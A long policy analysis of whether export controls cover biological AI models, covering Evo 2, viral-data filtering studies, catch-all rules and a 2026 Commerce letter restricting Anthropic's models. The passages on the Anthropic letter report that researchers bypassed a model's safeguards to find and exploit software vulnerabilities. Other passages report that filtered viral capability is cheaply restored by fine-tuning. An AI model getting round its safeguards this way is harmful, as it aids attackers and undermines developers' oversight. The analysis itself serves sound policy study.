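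The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) uses the letter A to mark entries that come from the Australia Group. Great Britain applies an amended version of the EU's 2009 dual-use regulation, while Northern Ireland applies the EU's current one, so the rules could differ within the UK if the two regulations' control lists diverge.

The UK's definitions for its military list would suit an AI model better than the Group's do. They cover information necessary for the development, production or use of "goods or software", while the Group's refer only to "a product". Their examples include "algorithms" and source code, neither of which the Group mentions. But those definitions apply to military items, and the UK's dual-use biological entries are in a separate annex.

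### The Group's statements on AI

After its July 2025 plenary in Sydney, the Australia Group (2025) reported that members had discussed "emerging technology including artificial intelligence, and noted both its benefits and risks". The Australia Group (2026) repeated this sentence, apart from a comma, after its June 2026 plenary in Paris. The group did not announce a control on AI, or a plan to write one, in either statement. In both, it also stressed effective controls on "intangible technology transfer", meaning the transfer of know-how without shipping a physical object, but it did not connect this to AI models.

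Brockmann gives several reasons why new technologies tend to be slow to reach the control lists. The Group meets at most twice a year and needs consensus. The technical features that could define an entry may still be changing, and governments may not want to lose business or disrupt scientific cooperation. Many governments prefer to advise companies and rely on controls that need no list entry. The synthesizer software was easier to list because the Group had already defined the machines and could attach the software to that definition.

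*As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response*, an August 2025 commentary in The Strategist, urged the Group to prioritize its work on AI. The Group issued an equipment list in October 2025 and a pathogen list in March 2026, and neither has an entry for AI models.

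## Whether a trained biological model falls under the Australia Group controls

The Australia Group's lists have no entry for biological models, so a model can fall under them in only two ways. Its weights can count as technology for a listed pathogen, toxin or machine, or the model can be part of the synthesizer software on the equipment list. Neither the Group nor BIS has published a ruling on whether any biological model meets either description. In a guide to AI and export controls, SIPRI describes how international standards apply to AI models as "open to interpretation" and finds that many governments are unclear about how to apply the standards.

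To be controlled as technology, the weights must pass three tests. First, they must be specific information necessary for developing, producing or using a listed item. Second, they must be "directly associated with" that item under the Group's text, or "required" for it under US and EU law. Third, they must not be exempt, for example because they are in the public domain. The first two tests don't apply if the weights are assessed as software, where control depends on the wording of a single entry.

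### A general structure predictor

A structure predictor such as AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists use such models on almost any protein, from human enzymes to viral coat proteins.

The weights fail the first test because the Group's definition covers only "specific" information, and they hold information about how proteins fold in general, even though they could help someone study a protein from the Ebola virus. The weights are specific to the predictor, since nobody can run it without them, but the predictor is not on any list.

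Even if officials read "specific" broadly, the weights would fail the "required" test in US and EU law. They work equally well for a listed virus and its harmless relatives, so they are not peculiarly responsible for the characteristics that get the virus listed. SIPRI makes a similar argument about basic machine-learning algorithms, saying that most would fail the "required" test even where the finished model is controlled. The same reasoning applies to weights that are equally general.

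The exemptions therefore hardly matter. A company that kept its predictor's weights secret would lose the public domain exemption but would not need one. Restrictions on a hosted service do not change the result either. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a model of viral genomes, the AlphaFold 3 web server does not allow predictions for certain viral proteins. This limits use of the server but does not change how specific the weights are to a listed virus.

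### Evo 2

Evo 2 continues a stretch of DNA letter by letter, much as a chatbot continues a text. Its developers left some viruses out of the training data to guard against misuse. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe these as viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants. *The time window before biological AI spreads* describes them more narrowly, as viruses that can infect human cells. The difference matters because the Australia Group's list includes African swine fever virus, which infects pigs but not people. The broader description seems right, since Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) also give it in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. If it is, the training data should have contained none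 of the listed human and animal viruses.

The exclusion does not cover bacteria, which the Australia Group also lists. Evo 2's training data includes a large public collection of bacterial genomes, so its developers could not show from the virus exclusion alone that the model learned nothing from a listed organism. They would have a better argument under the second test, because the weights reflect trillions of letters of DNA from every branch of life and are not peculiar to any listed bacterium.

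In practice, the third test determines Evo 2's status. The developers published the weights, code and training data, so the model is in the public domain under the Group's clause and outside the EAR. This would be true even if they had trained it on every listed virus. Excluding such viruses from the training data is a voluntary safeguard and does not affect the model's legal status while the weights are public.

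### The same model, tuned on a listed virus

Suppose a vaccine company downloads Evo 2 and fine-tunes it on unpublished sequences and laboratory measurements of Nipah virus, which is on the Australia Group list. The company keeps the new weights private, so the public domain exemption no longer applies. The exemption for basic scientific research probably doesn't apply either. Whether the weights are controlled then depends on the first two tests.

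BIS's example of the product that runs at 400 MHz suggests how the "required" test might work. Evo 2's published weights resemble technologies A, B and C, which get the product to 399 MHz, because they are useful for any genome. The fine-tuning resembles D and E because any new capability with Nipah virus comes from it. On this reading, only the changes to the weights are required technology. If the company had trained an adapter and left the original weights unchanged, the adapter would be the controlled part.

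A connection to the virus is not enough, though, because the information has to be for developing or producing it. That depends on what the company trained the model to do:

- A model that distinguishes Nipah virus from its relatives in patient samples provides information for a diagnostic test, which is not a listed item.
- A model that predicts which mutations would help the virus escape antibodies is harder to classify. The company wants the predictions for its vaccine, but they also describe how the virus could change, and the Group counts "design research" as development.
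- A model that proposes complete modified versions of the virus is the closest to the definition.

An unpublished protocol for growing a listed virus is an obvious example of technology, even though a laboratory can manage without any particular protocol. The company's lawyers could object that the weights are not "necessary" because nobody needs a model to grow Nipah virus, but the same reasoning would exclude the protocol.

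A stronger objection is that nobody can identify which weights produce a given ability. SIPRI's partial answer is to look at how the developer built the model. The way a developer selects and labels training data usually shows what the developer wanted, and a private data set made for one purpose makes it easier to decide whether the model is "required" for a listed item. A data set built from a single listed virus is about the clearest evidence of this kind. But SIPRI presents this approach only as a possibility and says it does not replace an ordinary assessment of the item.

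Among models exported on their own, the case for control is strongest for a trained biological model, but whether the controls apply is an open question. Brockmann and Héau (2025), in *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*, write of technology in general that deciding whether controls on it apply is "often particularly difficult".

If BIS decided that the weights were controlled, they would fall under entry 1E001. The company could probably still send them to a partner in Britain without a licence, because the EAR generally allow this for certain biological technology going to Australia Group members (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*). It would probably need a licence to send them to a partner in China or to share them with a Chinese employee working in the United States on a temporary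 visa.

### A model inside a synthesizer's software

Suppose a company makes DNA synthesizers of a listed type and builds a genome model into their operating program. The customer enters part of a gene, the model completes and adjusts the sequence, and the program directs the machine to make it. The program is designed for a listed machine and can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data, so it meets both conditions of the Group's software entry. The program is listed even if the company trained the model only on genes for industrial enzymes.

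The exemption for software on general sale probably does not apply, because a company that sells laboratory machines is likely to install and maintain the software itself. The public domain exemption covers only what the company has published. If the program uses Evo 2, anyone can export Evo 2's weights separately, but the company's program remains on the control list.

An update that contains only new weights is harder to classify. If the weights are part of the program, the software entry covers them. If they are technology, the Group's technology clause probably doesn't cover them, but the US control on technology for developing the synthesizer software might.

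| | General structure predictor | Evo 2 | Evo 2 privately tuned on a listed virus | Model in a listed synthesizer's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific information about a listed item | No | Probably not | Probably, depending on its task | Not part of the test |
| "Required" to develop or produce the item | No | No | Arguably, for what fine-tuning added | Not part of the test |
| Exemption | Only if published | Yes, because it is published | Probably none | Probably none |
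| Likely result | Not controlled | Not controlled | Unsettled | Controlled as software |

### Weights as stored data

A broader argument for coverage is that weights are a record of the data used to train them. The Group's definition of technical data includes instructions recorded on "disk, tape, read-only memories", and a weight file could be seen as another way of storing information. SIPRI says that technical data could "conceivably" include fully trained models. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a legal guide to the separate US rules on arms exports, likewise says that model weights "may be" controlled. Neither statement is about biological models.

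The argument is stronger if people can extract the training data from the model. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* that this is sometimes possible with the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They studied DNA from plasmids and bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of 888 groups of similar outputs, 85 matched training sequences over at least 500 letters, and the longest matches ran to 5,000.

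Related organisms have similar DNA, so a match does not prove that the model stored that particular sequence. The researchers' final filters left 22 matches, and their strictest check for similarity to other known sequences left only four. The results show that a genome model can store long stretches of its training data, but they do not suggest that it stores most of that data.

For Evo 2 this makes no legal difference, because the training data is public. It could matter for the vaccine company, whose measurements are secret. If a buyer could recover the measurements from the weights, exporting the weights would also export the measurements. The company would then need to classify them as if they were in a spreadsheet, and it would need a licence only if they were required for developing or producing the virus.

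### Answers as technical assistance

Another argument for coverage is that a model's answers to a virologist's questions are close to the technical assistance that the Group controls.

Several lawyers hold that a model's answers can fall under export controls. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the US definitions depend on what information is for, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer or an AI system wrote it. On this view, the exporter is most likely the company that runs the model. The article reports that the Law Reform Institute, a US legal organisation, tested models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that probably counted as controlled under the US arms rules in at least one category, although nobody built the items to check that the information was correct.

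Bloomfield and colleagues write that the EAR cover proprietary information about how to produce Nipah virus or ricin. The exclusion for published information may not apply to a model's answers, even if its developer used only public data, because the model can combine that data into something nobody has published. A Lawfare writer says more tentatively that the EAR definition "arguably sweeps in outputs from AI models". According to Just Security, neither BIS nor the State Department has issued authoritative guidance on the question.

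This argument applies better to chatbots, which can write laboratory protocols, than to biological models. A structure predictor's coordinates and Evo 2's DNA sequences do not resemble instruction or consulting. An unpublished sequence for a modified version of a listed virus might still count as technical data, but it is unclear whether a sequence without instructions would be "required" to make the virus.

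The argument also does not settle how the weights are classified. A developer who sends the weights abroad sends no answers, because the recipient produces them on its own computers. Just Security treats open-weight models as a separate issue, so it does not cover most biological models.

Controlling answers could also delay safety testing. Companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and many of the experts they need are foreign. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that sharing test results with these experts may require a licence. A first licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests within weeks. OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing".

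### The case against coverage

The main argument against coverage is that the technology clause always requires a listed item, and most biological models are not designed for a particular one. Developers train them on broad collections of sequences without knowing users' purposes. SIPRI warns that controls cannot cover every transfer of widely applicable models "without causing serious disruption to AI development and commercial trade".

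The same feature of the clause creates a more worrying gap. The lists name known organisms, so a model that designed a dangerous new virus might provide no information about any listed item. The entries on genetic elements narrow the gap, because an organism that contains a gene specific to a listed virus is also on the list. A model that modifies a listed virus is therefore likely to be designing a listed item. But the lists do not specify how much a gene can change before it stops being specific to the virus it came from. A pathogen with no such gene would not match any entry.

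Officials' actions also suggest that they do not think existing entries cover these models. In *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025), BIS expressed concern about biotechnology combined with AI and "biological design tools". It responded by controlling certain laboratory instruments and did not say that the models were already controlled. The same week, it published a new entry, 4E091, for the weights of very large models. This is weak evidence, because an agency can add a control without deciding what the older ones cover. The Australia Group's public statements do not settle the matter either.

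Publication is the main practical obstacle to applying the controls. Maiwald and colleagues write that developers typically release specialised biological models with open weights, which generally takes them outside the controls. So for most existing models, the harder questions about "specific" and "required" information do not arise. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) had already noted that releasing weights can let users get around a model's safeguards.

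### What biological models have designed

Models can already design organisms that match no entry on the control lists, though the published examples so far are viruses that infect bacteria. *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* describes megaDNA, a model trained on the genomes of these viruses. It generates genomes tens of thousands of letters long, with much of the gene organisation of natural ones. These genomes exist only on a computer, and they may not work even if they look natural.

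In a 2025 study, King and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo models to design complete bacteriophage genomes, based on a well-studied virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. They tested about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses, some of which differed considerably from any known natural virus.

Bacteriophages do not infect people, and none of the 16 phages matches an entry on the Australia Group's list. The technology clause therefore would not have covered the models even if their weights had been secret. The study does weaken one argument against coverage, that a genome model's output is too abstract to help anyone develop an organism. The Group's definition of development includes "design data", and these sequences were design data in an ordinary sense.

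It is much less clear that a model could do the same for a listed virus. The known virus used as a template has one of the smallest genomes of any virus and is easy to grow safely. Most of the designs failed, and the team consisted of specialists with a laboratory. NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported in spring 2026 that AI-enabled biological tools had made "steady, incremental" progress since its previous review.

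### Whether leaving out viral data works

The strongest safeguard that developers of open biological models commonly use is to leave dangerous data out of training. The developers of Evo 2 did this, as did the developers of ESM3, who removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data for the open version of their protein model. However, Epoch AI, a research organisation, surveyed 375 biological models and found that only about 3 percent had any safeguards.

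Some developers deliberately train models on viruses to study them. The developers of Protein Set Transformer judged the risk low partly because only 0.2 percent of the viruses in their training data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes two models whose training data includes human pathogens. Their developers argue that these models pose less risk than Evo because they analyse sequences rather than write new ones. This distinction could also matter legally, since a model that only analyses a virus is usually further from counting as information for developing one.

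The exclusion makes Evo 2 worse at tasks involving human viruses. Wei and colleagues compared the smaller version's predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses. The rank correlation was 0.034, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in ranking, so the predictions were almost useless.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on viral sequences. After about 29 hours on one advanced chip, the score rose to 0.164, which is still low but approaches that of ESM-2, an older protein model whose developers did not exclude viruses. The team also reports that, even without fine-tuning, the model's internal values contained information useful for predicting the effects of mutations.

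A second set of tests measured how well the model predicts the DNA of a virus it was not trained on. When the researchers fine-tuned it on close relatives of the virus, it took less than an hour of computing to perform as well as it does on harmless DNA from its original training data. Fine-tuning on more distant relatives helped much less. In one virus family the error measure fell by about 20 percent, and in another it did not improve significantly. Leaving a single species out of the training data therefore offers little protection if its close relatives remain available, while leaving out whole families offers more.

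These tests could not show how good Evo 2 would have been if its developers had included viruses in its training data. Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested the effect of excluding viral data from protein models. They trained pairs of models with the ESM-2 design, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One model in each pair learned from all available proteins and the other from the same data without viral proteins.

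In the largest model, filtering out viral proteins lowered the average score for predicting mutations in viral proteins by 0.124 on the same kind of correlation scale, and left the score for other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was greater in larger models, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as they grew.

The loss varied widely between virus families. Most of the average loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the score fell by 0.342. For the family that includes avian influenza virus, which is on the Australia Group's list, the score fell by only 0.018. ESM-2 models are relatively weak on viral proteins even without filtering, so there may have been little capability to remove in such cases.

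Fine-tuning on the missing proteins reversed the loss. Even for the largest model, full recovery took less than $80 of computing, or at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The 2025 control allowed about a million times as many operations for further training of open models. Recovery cost more for larger models, so the researchers think it could become a real obstacle for models much larger than these.

The study's limits matter for policy. The researchers trained only one model of each kind and used a single design, so other models may behave differently. They measured how well the models predict properties of viral proteins, and no established method converts such scores into a risk of harm. The $80 figure excludes the work of finding suitable data, although most of the relevant protein data is public.

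Because recovery costs little, someone can easily fine-tune a published model outside the export controls into the kind of private model that might fall within them. This involves no export if they download the weights and fine-tune them in their own country on public sequences. A licence requirement for the vaccine company's model could keep the company's unpublished measurements from a foreign buyer, but the buyer could still fine-tune its own copy of Evo 2 on public Nipah virus data.

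## Controls that apply without a list entry

Most narrow models match no list entry, but a company can still need a licence to export one. Some EAR rules depend on who will receive an item and how they will use it, and these rules cover EAR99 items. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a company, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026.

### Weapons programmes and military intelligence

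The rule most relevant to a protein design model is BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*. An exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it knows that someone will use the item to design, develop, produce or stockpile chemical or biological weapons. The rule applies in every country, and no licence exception overrides it. BIS decides applications case by case and denies a licence if the export would contribute materially to such weapons.

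A second rule covers people's activities as well as their exports. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires a US person to have a licence to support a chemical or biological weapons programme anywhere. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone in the United States. Support includes moving items between foreign countries and performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist the programme. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) confirmed that the rule applies even when the items involved are not subject to the EAR. An American consultant who fine-tuned Evo 2 for a weapons laboratory without a licence would therefore break the rule, even though anyone can download Evo 2.

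The same 2021 rule introduced controls on military intelligence, which matter more for a satellite detector. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* requires a licence if the exporter knows that an item is for a "military-intelligence end user" of certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Iran and Cuba. The term covers any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. The section also covers a "military-intelligence end use", which has to involve military items. Building the detector into a reconnaissance drone would be one example. Either the user or the use is enough to require a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

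A parallel section covers other military users and uses in a similar group of countries. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed revising both sections and adding controls on "military-support end users".

### What the exporter has to know

All these rules depend on the exporter's knowledge. BIS notes that the term "knowledge" includes "reason to know" and "encompasses more than positive knowledge". The EAR definition also covers being aware that something is highly probable, which officials can infer if an exporter consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. Suppose a foreign institute orders the private weights of a protein model from a company. If the institute's published work shows ties to a weapons programme and it refuses to explain the order, the company cannot safely claim ignorance.

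The standard rarely affects a model that anyone can download. If the weights count as published, they are not subject to the EAR, so the rules on exporting items do not apply to them. Even if the weights are still subject to the EAR, perhaps because the developer forbids users to pass them on, the developer seldom learns what any one person plans to do with them. A general suspicion that a few of ten thousand downloaders have bad intentions is not knowledge that someone will use the model to make a weapon. The rule on US persons also requires knowledge, so it is far more likely to apply to the consultant than to the developer who posted the weights.

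The knowledge requirement gives careful developers a reason to ask users fewer questions, because asking for each user's name, employer and purpose produces facts that could amount to knowledge. The definition of knowledge also covers deliberate avoidance of facts, which weakens this incentive, but that part would be hard to use against a developer who posts files on a public website, as is common in the field.

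The developer of a hosted model can learn much more about how it is used, because it can read the queries. If its logs contained queries from a military laboratory redesigning a toxin, the developer would have reason to know about the use. The rule on US persons covers services, so the developer would then probably need a licence to continue, even if answering a query is not an export.

### The EU's catch-all

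The EU has a similar provision, known as the catch-all, in Article 4 of its *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821*. The regulation defines dual-use items to include software and technology, so the catch-all can cover model weights. According to *Dual Use*, a guide from Austria's economy ministry (BMWET), applying the catch-all to an unlisted item requires a critical end use and knowledge of that use.

The critical uses are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the missiles that deliver them, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods. If the national authority informs an exporter that an item is or may be for one of these uses, the exporter needs an authorisation. An exporter that already knows of such a use must tell the authority, which decides whether to require an authorisation. In the United States, an exporter that knows an item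 is for a weapons programme needs a licence even if no official has decided to require one.

Member states can lower the standard from knowledge to suspicion. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) records that exporters in the Flemish and Walloon regions of Belgium need an authorisation if they have "grounds for suspecting" a critical use. A developer in Ghent who only suspects such a use could therefore need an authorisation that a developer in a country without such a law would not need.

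For a satellite detector, the military part of Article 4 is narrower than the US rule. It covers building an item into military goods, and using certain equipment or unfinished products to make or maintain those goods. An army that ran the detector on an ordinary office computer to study satellite images might be doing neither. The US rule would apply if the buyer was a military intelligence organisation of a listed country, whatever computer it used. EU sanctions against particular countries may close some of this gap.

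The catch-all has the same weakness as the US rules when developers post weights online, because a European developer is no more likely than an American one to know who downloads them.

### How is-informed letters work

The general rules rely on exporters to recognise a risk, but BIS can also make that judgement itself and tell a company, in an is-informed letter, that a specified export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The government does not publish the letters, which often precede broader public rules. They take effect at once, without the public comment that new regulations normally involve.

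Several sections of the EAR let BIS send them, each within its own limits. These include one covering military end uses and the sections already described.

| Section | Risk that BIS must identify | Where the risk must lie | What BIS can restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744.4(b) | Use in chemical or biological weapons | Anywhere | A specific export, or specified items going to a certain end user |
| 744.6(c) | Support by a US person for weapons programmes or military intelligence | Anywhere for chemical and biological weapons, named countries for military intelligence | The person's activities, even with items not subject to the EAR |
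| 744.21(b) | Military end use | Named countries, including China | Specific exports |
| 744.22(b) | Military-intelligence end use or user | Named countries, including China and Russia | Specific exports of any item subject to the EAR |

For chemical and biological weapons, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can issue the notice or direct someone else to issue it. If the notice is oral, the official must confirm it in writing within two working days. An exporter who knows of a weapons use needs a licence even without a notice.

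### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-purpose AI model, on 9 June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that it was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which had a more limited release and fewer safeguards. Fable's safeguards were meant to stop people from using it for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards and got the model to find vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them.

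On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before exporting either of two models to any country or providing it to any foreign person, wherever that person was (main sentence quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

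According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the requirement barred Anthropic from sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, or releasing them to foreign persons in the United States, including its own employees. The requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm. The company could not reliably check users' nationality at short notice, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

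Lutnick cited section 744.22(b), on diversion to military intelligence, and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of section 1758 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, cites an export control expert who said the department had never used its power to impose these interim controls before.

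Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be accurate, because he identified the kind of risk that section 744.22 requires but not the facts behind it. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

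In the two earlier US controls on AI, BIS described how a program had to work (0D521) and set a compute threshold (4E091). In the letter, Lutnick instead named two products, neither of which matched a list entry, and treated access to them as an export. He also avoided the limits of the 0Y521 series, such as the one-year expiry and the need for other departments to agree.

Section 744.22 was an awkward basis for a worldwide order. It lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" because of a risk involving the military intelligence services of the named countries. The exports do not have to go to those countries, since a buyer elsewhere could pass an item on, but an order covering every export to every foreign person is hard to describe as specific. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about military intelligence a factual basis, but called the worldwide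 reach "without precedent". Applications under section 744.22 also face a presumption of denial, which in principle would have applied to a British hospital seeking to use Fable as well as to a Russian intelligence agency.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the exclusion for published software gave Anthropic "a plausible out". This argument looks weak because the public could query Fable but could not obtain a copy of it.

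### The partial release and the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the requirement. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government had approved its users. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time.

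He withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had committed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane adds that Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a program that screens for prohibited uses, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

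Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but set no criteria for doing so and no appeal procedure.

### Objections and the government's answers

Many critics thought the evidence did not justify the response. Anthropic said that the reported technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Virginia Business reports that the signatories thought rival models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, were similarly capable of finding and exploiting flaws.

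The government's supporters described a more serious problem. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Outsiders could not check the facts on which the two sides disagreed. The later finding that Anthropic's safeguards were strong does not settle the dispute, because the company had improved them by then.

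Another objection was that the department had no published standard. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether officials had tested all models against the same standard, and what would persuade the department to lift the requirement. Without answers, other developers could not tell whether their models might face the same requirement. Some observers also suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

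Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, answered some of these criticisms at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a call that Amazon's chief executive had reportedly made to the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, adding that the government had evaluated the risks of disseminating the model. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments, but S&P Global does not mention any test results.

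Kessler confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter and said they did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval to issue an is-informed letter. His answer is consistent with the text of section 744.22. It is less convincing for the letter's other legal basis, section 1758, which sets up an interagency process for identifying emerging technologies. The House members had asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it.

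There was also a tension with the president's executive order of 2 June, which had created a voluntary system for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Spencer Fane points out that the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His reply suggests that BIS sees the possibility of a letter as a way to encourage companies to use the voluntary system. He also expected the government to write more rules on the release of advanced models.

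In a letter of 3 August, five senators argued that unpredictable restrictions would push companies and allied governments towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the June order (U.S. Senate, 2026). A single share price is weak evidence of a lasting shift, but the concern about reliability is reasonable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) makes a similar argument from Britain and recommends open-weight models as one of several ways for other countries to protect themselves. The senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days which legal powers it would use in future and how companies could contest a restriction.

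The Next Web (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's customers, the US company Legion LegalTech, had already sued on 23 June, asking a judge to vacate the order. Legion had been building Fable into its products, and its developers in Canada lost access. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* describes the company's argument that no export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models. Legion may be right about the list, but BIS does not need a list entry to send an is-informed letter. The stronger claim is that the department had no power to treat access as an export. Since the department withdrew the requirement a week later, the court may never need to decide.

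### Whether a letter could name a narrow model

If BIS wanted to stop an American company from exporting a private protein model that can redesign toxins, the model's EAR99 status would not stand in the way, because the power covers any item subject to the EAR. The natural basis would be section 744.4(b). It fits better than the section Lutnick used against Anthropic because it covers chemical and biological weapons anywhere in the world, so BIS would not have to connect the risk to a short list of countries.

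The section also lets BIS require a licence only for "a specific export" or for specified items going to "a certain end-user". A letter naming the model and one foreign institute would fit this wording easily, but one covering all foreign persons would not. BIS might then have to name customers individually or rely on section 1758 as well.

BIS would also have to conclude that the risk was unacceptable. Amazon's researchers could demonstrate the problem with Fable on a computer, whereas a comparable test of the protein model might require someone to make a toxin. But BIS does not have to publish its evidence, so weak evidence might not stop it from sending a letter. Weak evidence would matter more when the company applied for a licence, because BIS would then have to judge whether the export would contribute materially to a weapon. BIS also considers the importing country's nonproliferation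 record, so a vaccine laboratory in an allied country would have a reasonable chance of approval.

For a satellite detector, BIS would probably use section 744.22(b), or section 744.21(b) if the concern was an ordinary army unit. Analysing aerial images is a large part of a reconnaissance organisation's work, so the risk of diversion would be easier to explain than it was for a general-purpose chatbot. The letter would bind only the company that received it. A foreign competitor could still sell a similar detector if its product was not subject to the EAR.

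A letter about a narrow model could also avoid the most disputed question in the Anthropic case, which is whether access to a model is an export. If customers receive the weights and run them on their own computers, the company is clearly exporting something. A company with a dozen contract customers also knows where they are, so it could stop foreign deliveries and continue to serve American buyers. A free web service with anonymous users would be in much the same position as Anthropic, including the dispute over access. Foreign employees in the United States could be a problem for either kind of company, at least if the weights count as technology.

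University models are harder for BIS to restrict, because the exclusion for fundamental research can keep them outside the EAR even before publication. The law is less clear when a company receives a letter and then decides to post its weights. BIS could argue that the weights are subject to the EAR until they are public, and that making them available to foreign users is an export that needs a licence. The company could reply that the publication rule requires no official approval, and that blocking publication would violate its right to free speech. The encryption cases did not settle this question for model weights.

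An export letter about model weights fails once the weights are public, because they are no longer subject to the EAR and people abroad may already have copies. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can practically contain the global distribution of published models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls "can only function where physical chokepoints exist". That is a fair description of published models but too strong for hosted ones, since Anthropic was able to switch off Fable within hours.

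BIS could still restrict the help that Americans give to users of a published model. Under section 744.6(c), it can inform US persons that they need a licence for an activity because it could involve support for a biological weapons programme. For example, it could notify an American company with a contract to fine-tune Evo 2 for a particular foreign institute. Evo 2 being public would not exempt the company, because section 744.6 excludes published software only from its provisions on chip manufacturing. The institute could still download Evo 2 and fine-tune it without American help.

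## Ways to write a control for narrow models

A letter restricts a model for one company at a time. To control a class of narrow models, a government would need a list entry based on a property that separates them from other models. Governments and researchers have tried or proposed several such properties: what a model does, how much compute its developer used on a particular kind of data, which data it learned from, how well it performs on a test, and which instruments its developer needed.

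### Function: China's technology list

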